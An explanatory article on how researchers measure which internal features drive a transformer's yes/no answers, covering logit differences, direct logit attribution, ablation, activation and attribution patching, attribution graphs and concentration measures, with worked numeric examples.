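# How Transformers Answer Yes/No Questions: Fixed Patterns or Concepts

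## What happens inside a transformer when it answers yes or no

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Most models behind current chat assistants are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer handles a yes/no question like any other text. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and normally either "Yes" or "No" gets the highest score.

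A correct answer is weak evidence of how the network arrived at it. A model that answers "No" to "Is a whale a fish?" may contain a representation of whales as mammals and use it. Or it may be biased towards "No" on any question of that form, or on any sentence in which "whale" and "fish" appear close together. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside a network, try to tell these cases apart. One hypothesis they can test is that the answer is largely determined by a few internal features, mostly in early or middle layers, that are active for almost any yes/no prompt. Nobody has shown that this is true of transformers in general.

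### From the prompt to the scores

Given the prompt "Is a whale a fish? Answer:", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. The split differs between models, but typically would give eight tokens: "Is", "a", "whale", "a", "fish", "?", "Answer" and ":". The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). This becomes the starting vector at that token's position, and the layers update it one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

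Each layer consists of an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) block. Both compute an output from the current vector and add it to the stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the embedding and the other terms are what the two blocks of each layer added. Since the layers only add, an early contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer happens to add its negative. A feature in layer 3 can therefore affect the answer directly, without any later layer processing it further.

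Attention blocks contain several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares that position with itself and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position's vector. Only heads move information between positions. In the whale prompt, the answer comes after the colon, and the colon's own embedding contains nothing about animals. If the answer depends on the animal, some head must have carried information from "whale" to a later position. This can happen in stages, with information moving from "whale" to "fish" and then to the colon. The vector at "whale" never contains information from "fish", because "fish" comes later.

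An MLP block works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a kind of lookup. Each neuron has a set of input weights that detects some pattern in the stream. When the pattern is present, the neuron adds its own output vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly it activated. For example, one neuron might respond to sea animals at the "whale" position, and another might respond at the colon to the fact that a yes/no answer is due. Newer models use variants of the attention and MLP blocks, but the blocks still add their outputs to the stream. Llama 3 has gated MLPs, and DeepSeek-V3 routes each token through a few of many expert MLPs.

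After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one raw score per token. The softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials to produce probabilities.

### The logit difference

The yes/no decision, meaning the choice between the two answer tokens at the position where the answer begins, depends on only two of these scores. Researchers usually work with their difference:

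D = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

Suppose the whale prompt gives "Yes" a logit of 14.0 and "No" a logit of 16.5, so D = −2.5. The negative sign means that "No" is more probable, and the size of D shows by how much, since the softmax makes the probability of "Yes" divided by that of "No" equal to e^D. Here "No" is about twelve times as probable as "Yes", or 92% against 8% if one counts only those two tokens. With logits of 15.2 for "Yes" and 15.0 for "No", D would be +0.2, and "Yes" would be only slightly more probable, at 55% against 45%. Confidence in this sense is only a ratio between the probabilities of two tokens, and it need not match how often the model is right.

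"Yes", "yes" and "YES" are separate entries in the vocabulary, as are forms with a leading space. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses a True/False prompt ending in "Answer:" and reads the verdict from two sets of such variants, so that the result does not depend on which form a tokenizer favours. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also looks at all spellings of "yes" and "no", along with the two highest logits. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) computes the probability of "yes" from the two answer tokens alone. This makes models with different tokenizers easier to compare but discards any probability on other continuations, so a model gets a verdict even if its most likely next word is "Whales" or "It".

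The main reason for preferring logits to probabilities is that the logit difference splits into parts. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) states the split as an exact identity for any two answer tokens, which for "Yes" and "No" reads

D = (w·e + Σ w·a_i + Σ w·m_l) / ρ.

The terms e, a_i and m_l are the vectors that the embedding, each attention head and each MLP block add at the final position, and ρ is the root mean square of their sum. The vector w is the unembedding vector of "Yes" minus that of "No", adjusted for the learned weights of the final rescaling. A component pushes towards "Yes" if its output points along w and towards "No" if it points the opposite way. An output at right angles to w has no direct effect on the decision, however large it is. For example, the imagined neuron that responds to "a yes/no answer is due" might raise both logits by 5 and leave D unchanged.

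The −2.5 for the whale might thus be the sum of +0.1 from the embedding, −1.8 from the heads and −0.8 from the MLPs. This tally attributes each contribution only to the last component that wrote it. If an MLP at the "whale" position produced the information that whales are mammals and a head only moved it to the colon, the tally attributes the whole contribution to the head. Attribution graphs trace contributions further back by mapping, for one prompt, how features contributed to each other and to the output.

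### Features and how researchers find them

Each head or MLP block takes part in many unrelated computations, so researchers look for smaller pieces, which they call features. The word has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). Researchers can intervene on all four. For most purposes, it is enough to define a feature as a direction or unit inside the model that one treats as a single piece of the computation.

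Individual neurons are hard to match to concepts because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts.

A sparse dictionary is an attempt to undo this mixing. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary,

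x ≈ Σ α_i(x) f_i,

with nearly all of the weights α_i at zero for any given x. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, give a sense of the saving: an MLP layer in a modern model typically has over 10,000 neurons, while a sparse autoencoder can leave fewer than 100 active entries to examine.

Researchers use transcoders to study how an MLP turns one vector into the next, because a sparse autoencoder only describes what a vector contains. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) defines a transcoder as a model that learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, under a penalty that keeps most of its features inactive. It stands in for the MLP layer and is wider, with parts that are easier to interpret. The direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one at the same position is the product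 of how strongly the earlier feature fires on the prompt and how well its output direction matches the later feature's input direction. The second factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Every transcoder feature has such fixed connections, so they are not evidence of a fixed answering pattern. A feature's contribution stays constant across prompts only if its activation does too.

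*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of the MLP in their own layer and in every later layer. Replacing all the MLPs with these transcoders gives a "replacement model" built from features. This model is an imperfect copy and may reach the same output by a different mechanism, so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to generate hypotheses, then checks them by intervening in the original model.

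In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that single neurons give circuits as sparse as those from dictionaries if they are measured before the MLP's output matrix mixes them together. They argue that earlier comparisons wrongly measured MLPs after this mixing. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, but a neuron can still respond to unrelated things, which makes it harder to name.

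Dictionary features are also hard to name. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that how learned features relate to human concepts is still an open question, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats every label as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. The survey distinguishes features that predict some property, features that researchers can use to steer the output, and features that the model's own decision depends on. Each claim needs a different test. A feature labelled "marine mammals" might activate on every mention of whales and still play no part in producing the "No".

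### Two hypotheses and what they predict

Pattern-based answering means that the answer follows from the form of the prompt or from surface cues that usually go with one answer. In the rigid version, the same features favor the same answer regardless of the question's content. In a looser version, their effect depends on which words tend to occur together. Concept-based answering means that the answer depends on an internal representation of the property in question (here, being a fish) that holds across wordings and cases. This second definition follows Barez and colleagues, for whom a concept is a reusable unit of information that one can identify in different contexts. A feature for "this is a yes/no question" may well represent a concept in their sense, but not the one needed to decide whether a whale is a fish.

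The hypotheses come apart under three kinds of change.

| Change | Pattern-based answering predicts | Concept-based answering predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same correct answer: "Do whales belong to the fishes?" | D stays put if the pattern is rigid, and may drift or change sign if the cues have changed | The sign of D stays, and features for the same property support it |
| One word reverses the correct answer: "Is a trout a fish?" | D stays about the same, or follows word association | D changes sign, and the features for the property change with it |
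| Text unchanged, representation of the whale altered to that of a fish | D hardly moves | D moves towards "Yes" |

Rewording the question provides the weakest evidence of the three tests, because a model rigidly biased towards "No" passes it perfectly. Stability under paraphrase is useful evidence only if the same model also changes its answer when it should.

For that second test, researchers use minimal pairs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds them from sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", so that topic and sentence form cancel out. The pairs avoid the word "not" because negation activates a separate direction in the model, which would confound the comparison. Even with minimal pairs, a model could sometimes answer by word association, since words like "trout" and "fish" occur together often enough to produce a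 "Yes" on their own. Cases where association and fact disagree are better tests. For example, a jellyfish is not a fish, despite its name, but a seahorse is. The model must also have the relevant fact. If it cannot tell what a seahorse is in any other setting, a wrong answer reveals little about how it uses concepts.

The third test edits the network's internal state. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, describes setting the state at chosen layers to chosen values and letting the later layers compute from there. If changing the country in the model's internal state changes its answer from "Ottawa" to "Canberra", the representation of the country helps determine the answer about the capital. The edit replaces only the part of the state that lies along the concept's directions. This restriction matters for the whale because copying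 the whole vector from a trout prompt would also copy every association of the word "trout", and a change to "Yes" would then be much weaker evidence that the model uses the concept. If the edit fails to change the answer, the model may not use the concept, or it may represent it in a second place that the edit missed.

The architecture lets a model combine these ways of answering, because the stream adds up whatever the components contribute. Zhou and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues both describe shortcuts working alongside more genuine computation in the same model. Suppose an answer bias, a leaning that does not depend on the question's content, adds +1.0 to D on every prompt, while content-sensitive features add −3.5 for the whale and +2.0 for the trout. The totals, −2.5 and +3.0, both give the right answer. If the bias were +4.0 instead, the whale's total would be +0.5, a wrong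 "Yes", even though the content-sensitive features contributed the same amount as before. Zhou and colleagues therefore score accuracy (whether D has the right sign) separately from sensitivity (whether D moves in the right direction when the question changes).

Most of the evidence concerns answers that the model gives in a single forward pass, without writing out any reasoning first. *Coherence Under Commitment* gives two reasons for this choice. The answer then depends on one measurable token, and written reasoning can be an unreliable account of what produced the answer. However, the test may understate what the model can do. A model that first writes "Whales are warm-blooded and breathe air, so they are mammals" receives those tokens as input, and its attention heads at the final position can take the answer from that text. Any use of the concept would then have happened in earlier passes,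 and analyzing only the last pass would miss it.

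## How the influence of internal features on an answer is measured

A feature's influence in a single forward pass is how much it contributes to D, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Researchers measure this in several ways, which can give different results for the same feature on the same prompt. The results differ most for the features that the pattern hypothesis concerns. A feature that adds the same amount to D on every yes/no prompt gets a large score under some measures and zero under others.

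### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest measure uses the fact that D splits into a sum. If feature i fires at the final position with activation α_i and writes along the direction f_i, its direct contribution is

c_i = α_i (w · f_i) / ρ,

where w is the unembedding vector of "Yes" minus that of "No" and ρ is the root mean square from the final rescaling. One run of the model on one prompt gives this number for every feature at once, in the same units as D. A feature with activation 4, w · f_i = −1.5 and ρ = 5 contributes −1.2, a moderate push towards "No".

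Like the tally over heads and MLPs, direct logit attribution assigns each contribution only to the last component that wrote it, so a feature that fires at "whale" gets no score. An early feature at the colon may affect the answer mostly by activating an MLP feature ten layers later, but the formula assigns that effect to the later feature. The method is likely to understate early features because they have the most layers left to act through. If late features dominate D under this measure, that is weak evidence against the hypothesis that a few early features largely determine the answer.

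Dividing by ρ adds another error. All components share ρ, so removing a feature with a large output rescales every other contribution, even if that output is at right angles to w.

### Ablation

Ablation measures influence by taking the feature away. A researcher runs the model on prompt x, runs it again with the feature's activation set to a reference value r, and takes the difference:

Δ_i = D(x) − D(x with α_i = r).

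The reference value is either zero or the feature's average over some set of prompts. Later layers compute from the altered stream, so Δ_i includes the indirect routes that direct attribution misses. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) call this the total effect of a feature in *circuit-tracer*, which presents an open-source library for finding feature circuits. Measuring it takes an extra forward pass per feature. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position, so the eight-token whale prompt would need roughly 800 passes.

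Setting a feature to zero and setting it to its mean can give very different results. Zero is an ordinary value for a typical dictionary feature, which is inactive on most text, but a feature that fires on every yes/no prompt is never zero on those prompts. Setting it to zero puts the later layers in an unfamiliar state, which can change D for reasons unrelated to the feature's normal role. Using the mean avoids this problem, but the result depends on the reference prompts. If they are all yes/no questions, the feature's mean is close to its value on any one of them, so Δ_i is near zero. Averaging over ordinary text instead would restore most of the effect, so a mean ablation is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were averaged. Miller and colleagues, whom Ameisen and colleagues cite, found that circuit scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation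 method.

Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, changing its output at each of them can count the same effect twice. For example, what the feature writes in layer 2 may already cause part of what the transcoder reconstructs in layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with "constrained patching". They compute the altered MLP outputs once for a range of layers, hold them at those values, and let the model run normally only after the range ends. The measurement therefore excludes indirect effects within the range.

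### Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Activation patching replaces a value with the one from another prompt. Take the whale question as the base prompt b and "Is a trout a fish?" as the source prompt s. The researcher stores the internal values from the trout run, reruns the whale prompt with component i set to its trout value, and computes

P_i = D(b) − D(b with h_i = h_i(s)).

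The prompts should have the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Both values come from real prompts, so the patched state is less artificial than one where a value is set to zero, but it may still be a combination that no prompt would produce.

Suppose again that an answer bias adds +1.0 to D on every prompt, while content-sensitive features add −3.5 for the whale and +2.0 for the trout. If the contributions simply add up and ρ stays fixed, the methods give these scores on the whale prompt:

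| Measure | Bias feature | Content-sensitive features |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| Ablation to zero | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| Ablation to the mean of the two prompts | 0 | −2.75 |
| Patching from the trout prompt | 0 | −5.5 |

Patching doesn't measure the effect of anything the two prompts share. It is therefore good at finding content-sensitive features, but it can't test whether features common to all yes/no prompts dominate. If the bias were +4.0, the model would answer "Yes" for the whale, but the patching scores would be the same.

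The same gap affects a standard way of scoring whole circuits. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, describe it as a normalised logit difference. One keeps the k highest-ranked components at their base values, patches all the others from the source prompt, and computes

Faith(k) = (D_k − D_0) / (D_all − D_0),

where D_0 is the result with everything patched and D_all the result with nothing patched. In the example, D_all is −2.5 and D_0 is +3.0. If a few components alone give D_k = −1.4, their faithfulness is 0.8. A circuit can score a perfect 1.0 without containing the bias feature at all, since that feature contributes +1.0 whether or not anyone patches it. The score can also exceed 1, if the circuit leaves out components that push against the answer.

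Patching one component at a time also misses features that can substitute for each other. If either of two features is enough to produce "No", patching one leaves the other in place, so both score near zero. A complete account would require patching every subset of components. According to Arora and colleagues, this takes 2^n forward passes for n components, which is feasible only for tiny circuits.

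Even single-component patching needs a forward pass per component. Attribution patching replaces all of these passes with a linear estimate:

G_i = (h_i(b) − h_i(s)) · ∂D/∂h_i, with the gradient taken at b.

Attribution patching takes two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get every gradient, so the computation hardly grows with the number of features. Hanna and colleagues describe such estimates as faster but of lower quality. The estimates are wrong where D does not change linearly with a feature's activation. Suppose a feature contributes −2 to D once its activation reaches 1, and higher activations add nothing. Its activation is 3 on the whale prompt and 0 on the trout prompt. Patching the feature gives the true effect of −2, but attribution patching gives zero because the gradient at 3 is zero.

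Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient over m points on the straight line between the two states. Here the gradient is −2 along a third of the line and zero on the rest, so the average is −2/3. Multiplying that by the difference in activation, 3, gives −2. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies the same averaging to an injected concept vector, summing the effects as the vector's strength rises from zero to its target.

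*Matryoshka Attribution* instead learns its ranking of components by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random budget k, keeps roughly the k top-scoring components, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. On a public benchmark for locating circuits, the method's area under the faithfulness curve averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A value of 5.6 means that the selected subsets often produced logit differences several times larger than the whole model's. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the metric and add a second one, which counts how often the kept components still favour the right token. The benchmark's tasks are name completion, arithmetic and multiple choice, so it is unclear how the ranking of methods carries over to yes/no judgments.

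### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces how one feature led to another on a single prompt, whereas the methods above only give each component a score. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs from a replacement model, in which cross-layer transcoder features replace the MLPs. On its own, this model is too inaccurate to explain much. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement's most likely token matched the original's on only about half of a test set that excluded the most predictable tokens.

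The researchers next correct the replacement model for the prompt being studied. They take the attention patterns and rescaling denominators from the original model's run and hold them fixed. At each layer and position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoders' reconstruction. The replacement model's logits then match the original's exactly. The corrections guarantee this match, and only for this prompt, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

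The graph then has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings, active features, error terms and outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the dictionary explains them. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

e(s→t) = α_s · v(s→t),

where α_s is the source's activation and v(s→t) adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. With attention and rescaling fixed, all of these routes are linear. The edges into a feature therefore add up exactly to its input before the activation function. One backward pass from a node gives all of its incoming edges.

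For a yes/no decision, the choice of output node affects which features appear to cause the answer. By default, circuit-tracer attributes from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if these already cover 95% of the probability. It can also attribute from the difference between two logits. A feature that raises both logits equally, like the imagined neuron for "a yes/no answer is due", has a large edge to each logit but no edge to their difference, D. If the graph starts from the "No" logit alone, that feature may look like one of the main causes of the answer, although it doesn't affect the choice between yes and no.

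To get a single influence score per node, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total going into the target:

A_ts = |e(s→t)| / Σ_u |e(u→t)|.

Each entry of the matrix A is now the share of a target's input that one source supplies directly. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. The entries of A² add up all the two-step paths between two nodes, those of A³ all the three-step paths, and so on. The total over all paths is

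B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1 − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The graph has no loops, so the series ends at the longest path. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing what a model knows, uses the same closed form to find the parts to edit.

Consider a feature F that supplies 0.6 of the input to a middle node M. M supplies 0.5 of the output's input, and F also supplies 0.1 of it directly. The path through M has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so

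influence of F = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

Direct attribution would have given F only 0.1. M has an influence of 0.5, but 0.3 of that comes from F and is also counted in F's influence. Adding up influence over features in different layers therefore counts some paths more than once. Only the shares of the nodes without inputs (the embeddings and error terms) sum to 1.

This last fact provides a way to check the graph. Suppose that F receives input only from token embeddings, that embeddings also supply the other 0.4 of M's input, and that an error node supplies the remaining 0.4 of the output's input. The embeddings then account for 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 of the total influence, and the error node for 0.4. Ameisen and colleagues call the embeddings' share the replacement score. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which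 presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores of about 0.8 on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

A raw graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. To prune it, researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until they cover a set share of the total influence, 80% by default. They then prune the remaining edges in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27. The number of features that seem to contribute to an answer therefore depends heavily on a threshold that the researchers call arbitrary.

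Ameisen and colleagues then draw simplified diagrams from the pruned graphs by hand. They often leave out parts they consider necessary but "boring", such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt. The yes/no equivalent would be a feature for "this is a yes/no question", which is the kind of feature the pattern hypothesis is about. Its absence from a published diagram is no evidence that its influence is small, so one would have to check the full graph.

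### What influence scores hide

Taking absolute values removes the sign of each contribution. An influence of 0.4 could be a push towards "Yes" or "No", and one has to check the signed edges to find out which. Two features that add +3 and −3 to D both rank as highly influential, though together they contribute nothing. A single feature's effects can also cancel. If F raises M, which adds 1.5 to D, and F also directly subtracts 1.5 from D, removing F may leave D unchanged even though F has a high influence score. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead, but this would discard every feature that works by inhibition.

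Normalisation also means that a feature's influence score can change between prompts even when its contribution does not. The normalised inputs to each node sum to 1, whether D is 0.2 or 8, so a feature that adds +1.0 on every prompt may have a large share on a prompt where little else contributes and a small share on another. A comparison across prompts therefore needs the signed edge weights as well as the shares.

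Dictionaries can also split one general mechanism into many specific features. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A general leaning towards "No" could be spread over many features in the same way, and someone analysing single features might then mistake it for sensitivity to content. To deal with this, the researchers group related features into "supernodes" by hand, which they admit is subjective.

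The graph also leaves out inactive features, though a model may answer "No" partly because some feature did not fire. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known entities suppress a group of "can't answer" features, and the graph for a question about a known entity does not show the suppressed ones. The usual remedy is to compare two prompts and include any feature that fires on at least one of them.

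To test how well influence scores predict what happens in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the output distribution changed. Influence predicted the change best, followed by direct edges to the output and then activation strength. Between pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of ablation was 0.72. These results support using influence to identify which features matter, but they are weaker support for the details of a graph, because the corrected replacement model drifts from the original when disturbed. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

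Interventions on single graphs also need some caution. With attention frozen, a change to a feature is almost certain to affect its direct neighbours as the graph predicts, since each edge is a fixed linear weight, so only the effects further downstream test the graph. Researchers also tend to use strong interventions. Hanna and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google, completes a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set "California" features to ten times their usual activation, the top answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, but it gives a poor estimate of how much those features contribute at their normal strength.

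### Attention attribution

When attention is frozen, the graph does not explain why a head moved information from one position rather than another. In a multiple-choice question, it may show that the model answered "B" because a head copied "B" from the option list, but not why the head attended to that option rather than the others, which is what needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues say this omission makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

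Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the method to cover this. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the vector at the position that receives information (the query side) and the vector at the position it comes from (the key side). If both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j α_i β_j (f_i · W f_j) + terms for biases and errors,

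where α_i and β_j are activations on the query and key sides and W is the head's combined query-key matrix. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features drew the head's attention. The method also splits each edge of the graph among the heads that carried it. A head's share depends on how strongly it attended and on how well its output matrices map the source feature onto the target feature.

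One experiment traced which features influenced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer when it was told to answer yes or no to the question "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", but it answers "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both received strong input from features at the "banana" token, many of them generic noun features, and these inputs did not make clear why the answers differed. The difference was in which attention heads carried the input. One set carried it when the color was right, and another set when it was wrong. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raised the attention scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, and "red" did the reverse.

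To check this, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, only in the query input to these heads. The answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The question's content determined which heads carried the information. But someone trying to distinguish patterns from concepts with only a frozen-attention graph would see generic noun features feeding both answers, and might conclude that the content hardly mattered.

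Attention attribution explains attention scores, but the softmax turns scores into weights by comparing positions, so a head may attend to "banana" partly because every other position scored low. Finding those cases still takes manual inspection. The number of possible routes through heads also grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. This loses some precision because the contributions that pass through MLPs are no longer exactly linear.

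### Backup heads and relay tokens

Ablating a feature or head can leave D almost unchanged even when it contributed a lot to D, because other components may compensate. Suppose that a head contributes −1.8 to the whale's D of −2.5. If ablating it causes a later head that was contributing nothing to add −1.5, D only rises to −2.2, so the ablation gives the first head a score of −0.3.

Kamath and colleagues seem to have encountered this effect with a prompt in which the model repeats the name "Sally" after "Aunt". To stop the repetition, they had to change the input to the heads that contributed most to carrying the name forward, roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suggest that later heads start attending to the name when earlier ones stop, and call this the "hydra head" effect, but leave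 a detailed study for later work. A small ablation effect therefore shows that the model can do without a component, but doesn't show that the component contributed nothing. Holding the later components fixed gives an estimate of its contribution in the ordinary run.

Information can also reach the answer indirectly, through other tokens. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested on questions about images do worse if the question comes before the image. They proposed "prompt echoing", which repeats the question after the image. To find out what the answer depends on, they blocked attention from the final position to the question in all 36 text layers of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Every other position could still attend to the question. They tested this on 250 images, each paired with a yes/no question.

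When the question came after the image, blocking the final position's attention to the question lowered accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532. Blocking a random span of the same size changed accuracy by less than 0.01. When the question came before the image, blocking the question had no measurable effect, and blocking the image lowered accuracy by 0.096. So the final position takes information directly from the question when the question is close to it, but blocking this attention does not remove the question from the computation. The prompt continues after the question with an instruction to answer yes or no, whose tokens can attend to the question in early layers, and the final position can then attend to those tokens.

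Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the partial drop in accuracy to this relay. The architecture allows this route, but they did not test it in isolation, and the accuracies leave little room to measure it. If guessing gives 0.5, the model started only 0.088 above chance and lost 0.056 of that. The relay could also explain another of their results, that blocking the final position from attending to the image changed nothing when the question came last. The question tokens come after the image, so they could have passed on the image information needed for the answer. Accuracy also misses any change in D that does not change its sign.

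In the whale prompt, information can also reach the colon indirectly. The question mark and "Answer" come after "whale" and "fish" but before the colon, so they can pass information about both words to it. If blocking attention from the colon to "whale" left D at −2.5, the answer could still depend entirely on "whale". To rule that out, one would have to block the paths through the tokens in between as well, or change the representation of "whale" before any later token attends to it.

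## When a feature counts as dominant and when as insensitive to the prompt

The pattern hypothesis is that a few features account for most of the influence on the answer, and that these features contribute nearly the same amount whatever the question is. Either claim could be true without the other. Three features might supply almost all of D while their contributions depend heavily on the question, or five hundred weak features might together produce a constant push towards "No". Testing the hypothesis therefore requires separate measures of concentration and insensitivity to the prompt.

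### Measures of concentration

If feature i contributes c_i to D on some prompt, its share of the absolute influence is

s_i = |c_i| / Σ_j |c_j|.

The absolute values are necessary because contributions can cancel. For example, contributions of +3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, and dividing by that sum would give the first feature a share of 3,000%.

Take a model in which only three features are active, with contributions of +3, −2 and +1.5. The absolute values add up to 6.5, so the shares are 46%, 31% and 23%. Several statistics can summarise these shares:

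| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k share | Sum of the k largest shares | 46% for k = 1, 77% for k = 2 |
| Features needed for 80% | Smallest number of features whose shares reach 80% | 3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 if all shares are equal, close to 1 if one feature out of many has nearly everything | 0.15 |
| Effective number of features | e^H, where H = −Σ s_i ln s_i is the entropy of the shares | 2.9 |
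| Mean layer | Σ s_i ℓ_i, where ℓ_i is the feature's layer | 8.3, if the layers are 4, 6 and 20 |

To get the Gini coefficient, one ranks the n shares from smallest (r = 1) to largest (r = n) and computes

G = (2/n) Σ r s_r − (n + 1)/n.

The Gini coefficient, G, depends on which features one counts. Adding 97 inactive features to the example raises G from 0.15 to 0.97 without changing anything about the model. A sparse dictionary has thousands of inactive features on any prompt, so its G is close to 1 almost regardless of how the contributions are spread among the active features. The other measures ignore features that contribute nothing.

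*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes entropy over all features and layers to compare correct with hallucinated answers about images. It bases each feature's share on how strongly the feature activates. A feature can activate strongly without affecting D, so for a yes/no decision the shares should come from contributions to D instead.

The mean layer can also be misleading. In the example it is 8.3, although no feature is near layer 8. A histogram of influence by layer would show two features early in the model and one late.

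Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, pruned attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B to the most influential features. Keeping 40% of the influence left roughly 40 to 80 features per graph, and keeping 70% left about 585 on their denser graphs. The influence was therefore spread across far more than a few features. But the prompts were not yes/no questions, and the graphs count a feature again at every token position where it fires.

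Influence scores from a graph also overlap, since they count some paths more than once. In their paper on the neuron basis, Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept each neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total they were explaining. This left 257 neurons, whose attributions add up to at least 128% of that total. A top-k share is easiest to interpret when the signed contributions sum to D, as they do in direct logit attribution.

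### A dominant feature may not distinguish "Yes" from "No"

Suppose that two of the three features in the example are constant. They contribute +3 and −2 on every yes/no prompt. The third contributes +1.5 when the correct answer is "Yes" and −1.5 when it is "No". Then

D = 3 − 2 + 1.5 = +2.5 if the correct answer is "Yes", and

D = 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5 if it is "No".

The model gets every question right. The two constant features have 77% of the absolute influence on every prompt, so they dominate in that sense. But D differs by 3 between the two kinds of question, and all of that difference comes from the feature with the smallest share.

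Ablation makes the constant features look even more important. Setting features to zero has these effects:

| Features removed | D if "Yes" is correct | D if "No" is correct | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.5 | −0.5 | All correct |
| The constant +3 | −0.5 | −3.5 | Always "No" |
| The constant −2 | +4.5 | +1.5 | Always "Yes" |
| The content-sensitive feature | +1 | +1 | Always "Yes" |
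| Both constants | +1.5 | −1.5 | All correct |

Removing the +3 feature turns every answer to "No", even though the feature carries no information about any question. The content-sensitive feature can move D by at most 1.5 in either direction, so the model can give both answers only if the constants sum to between −1.5 and +1.5. They sum to +1, and removing either one takes the sum out of that range. Removing both makes the sum zero, and the model still answers every question correctly.

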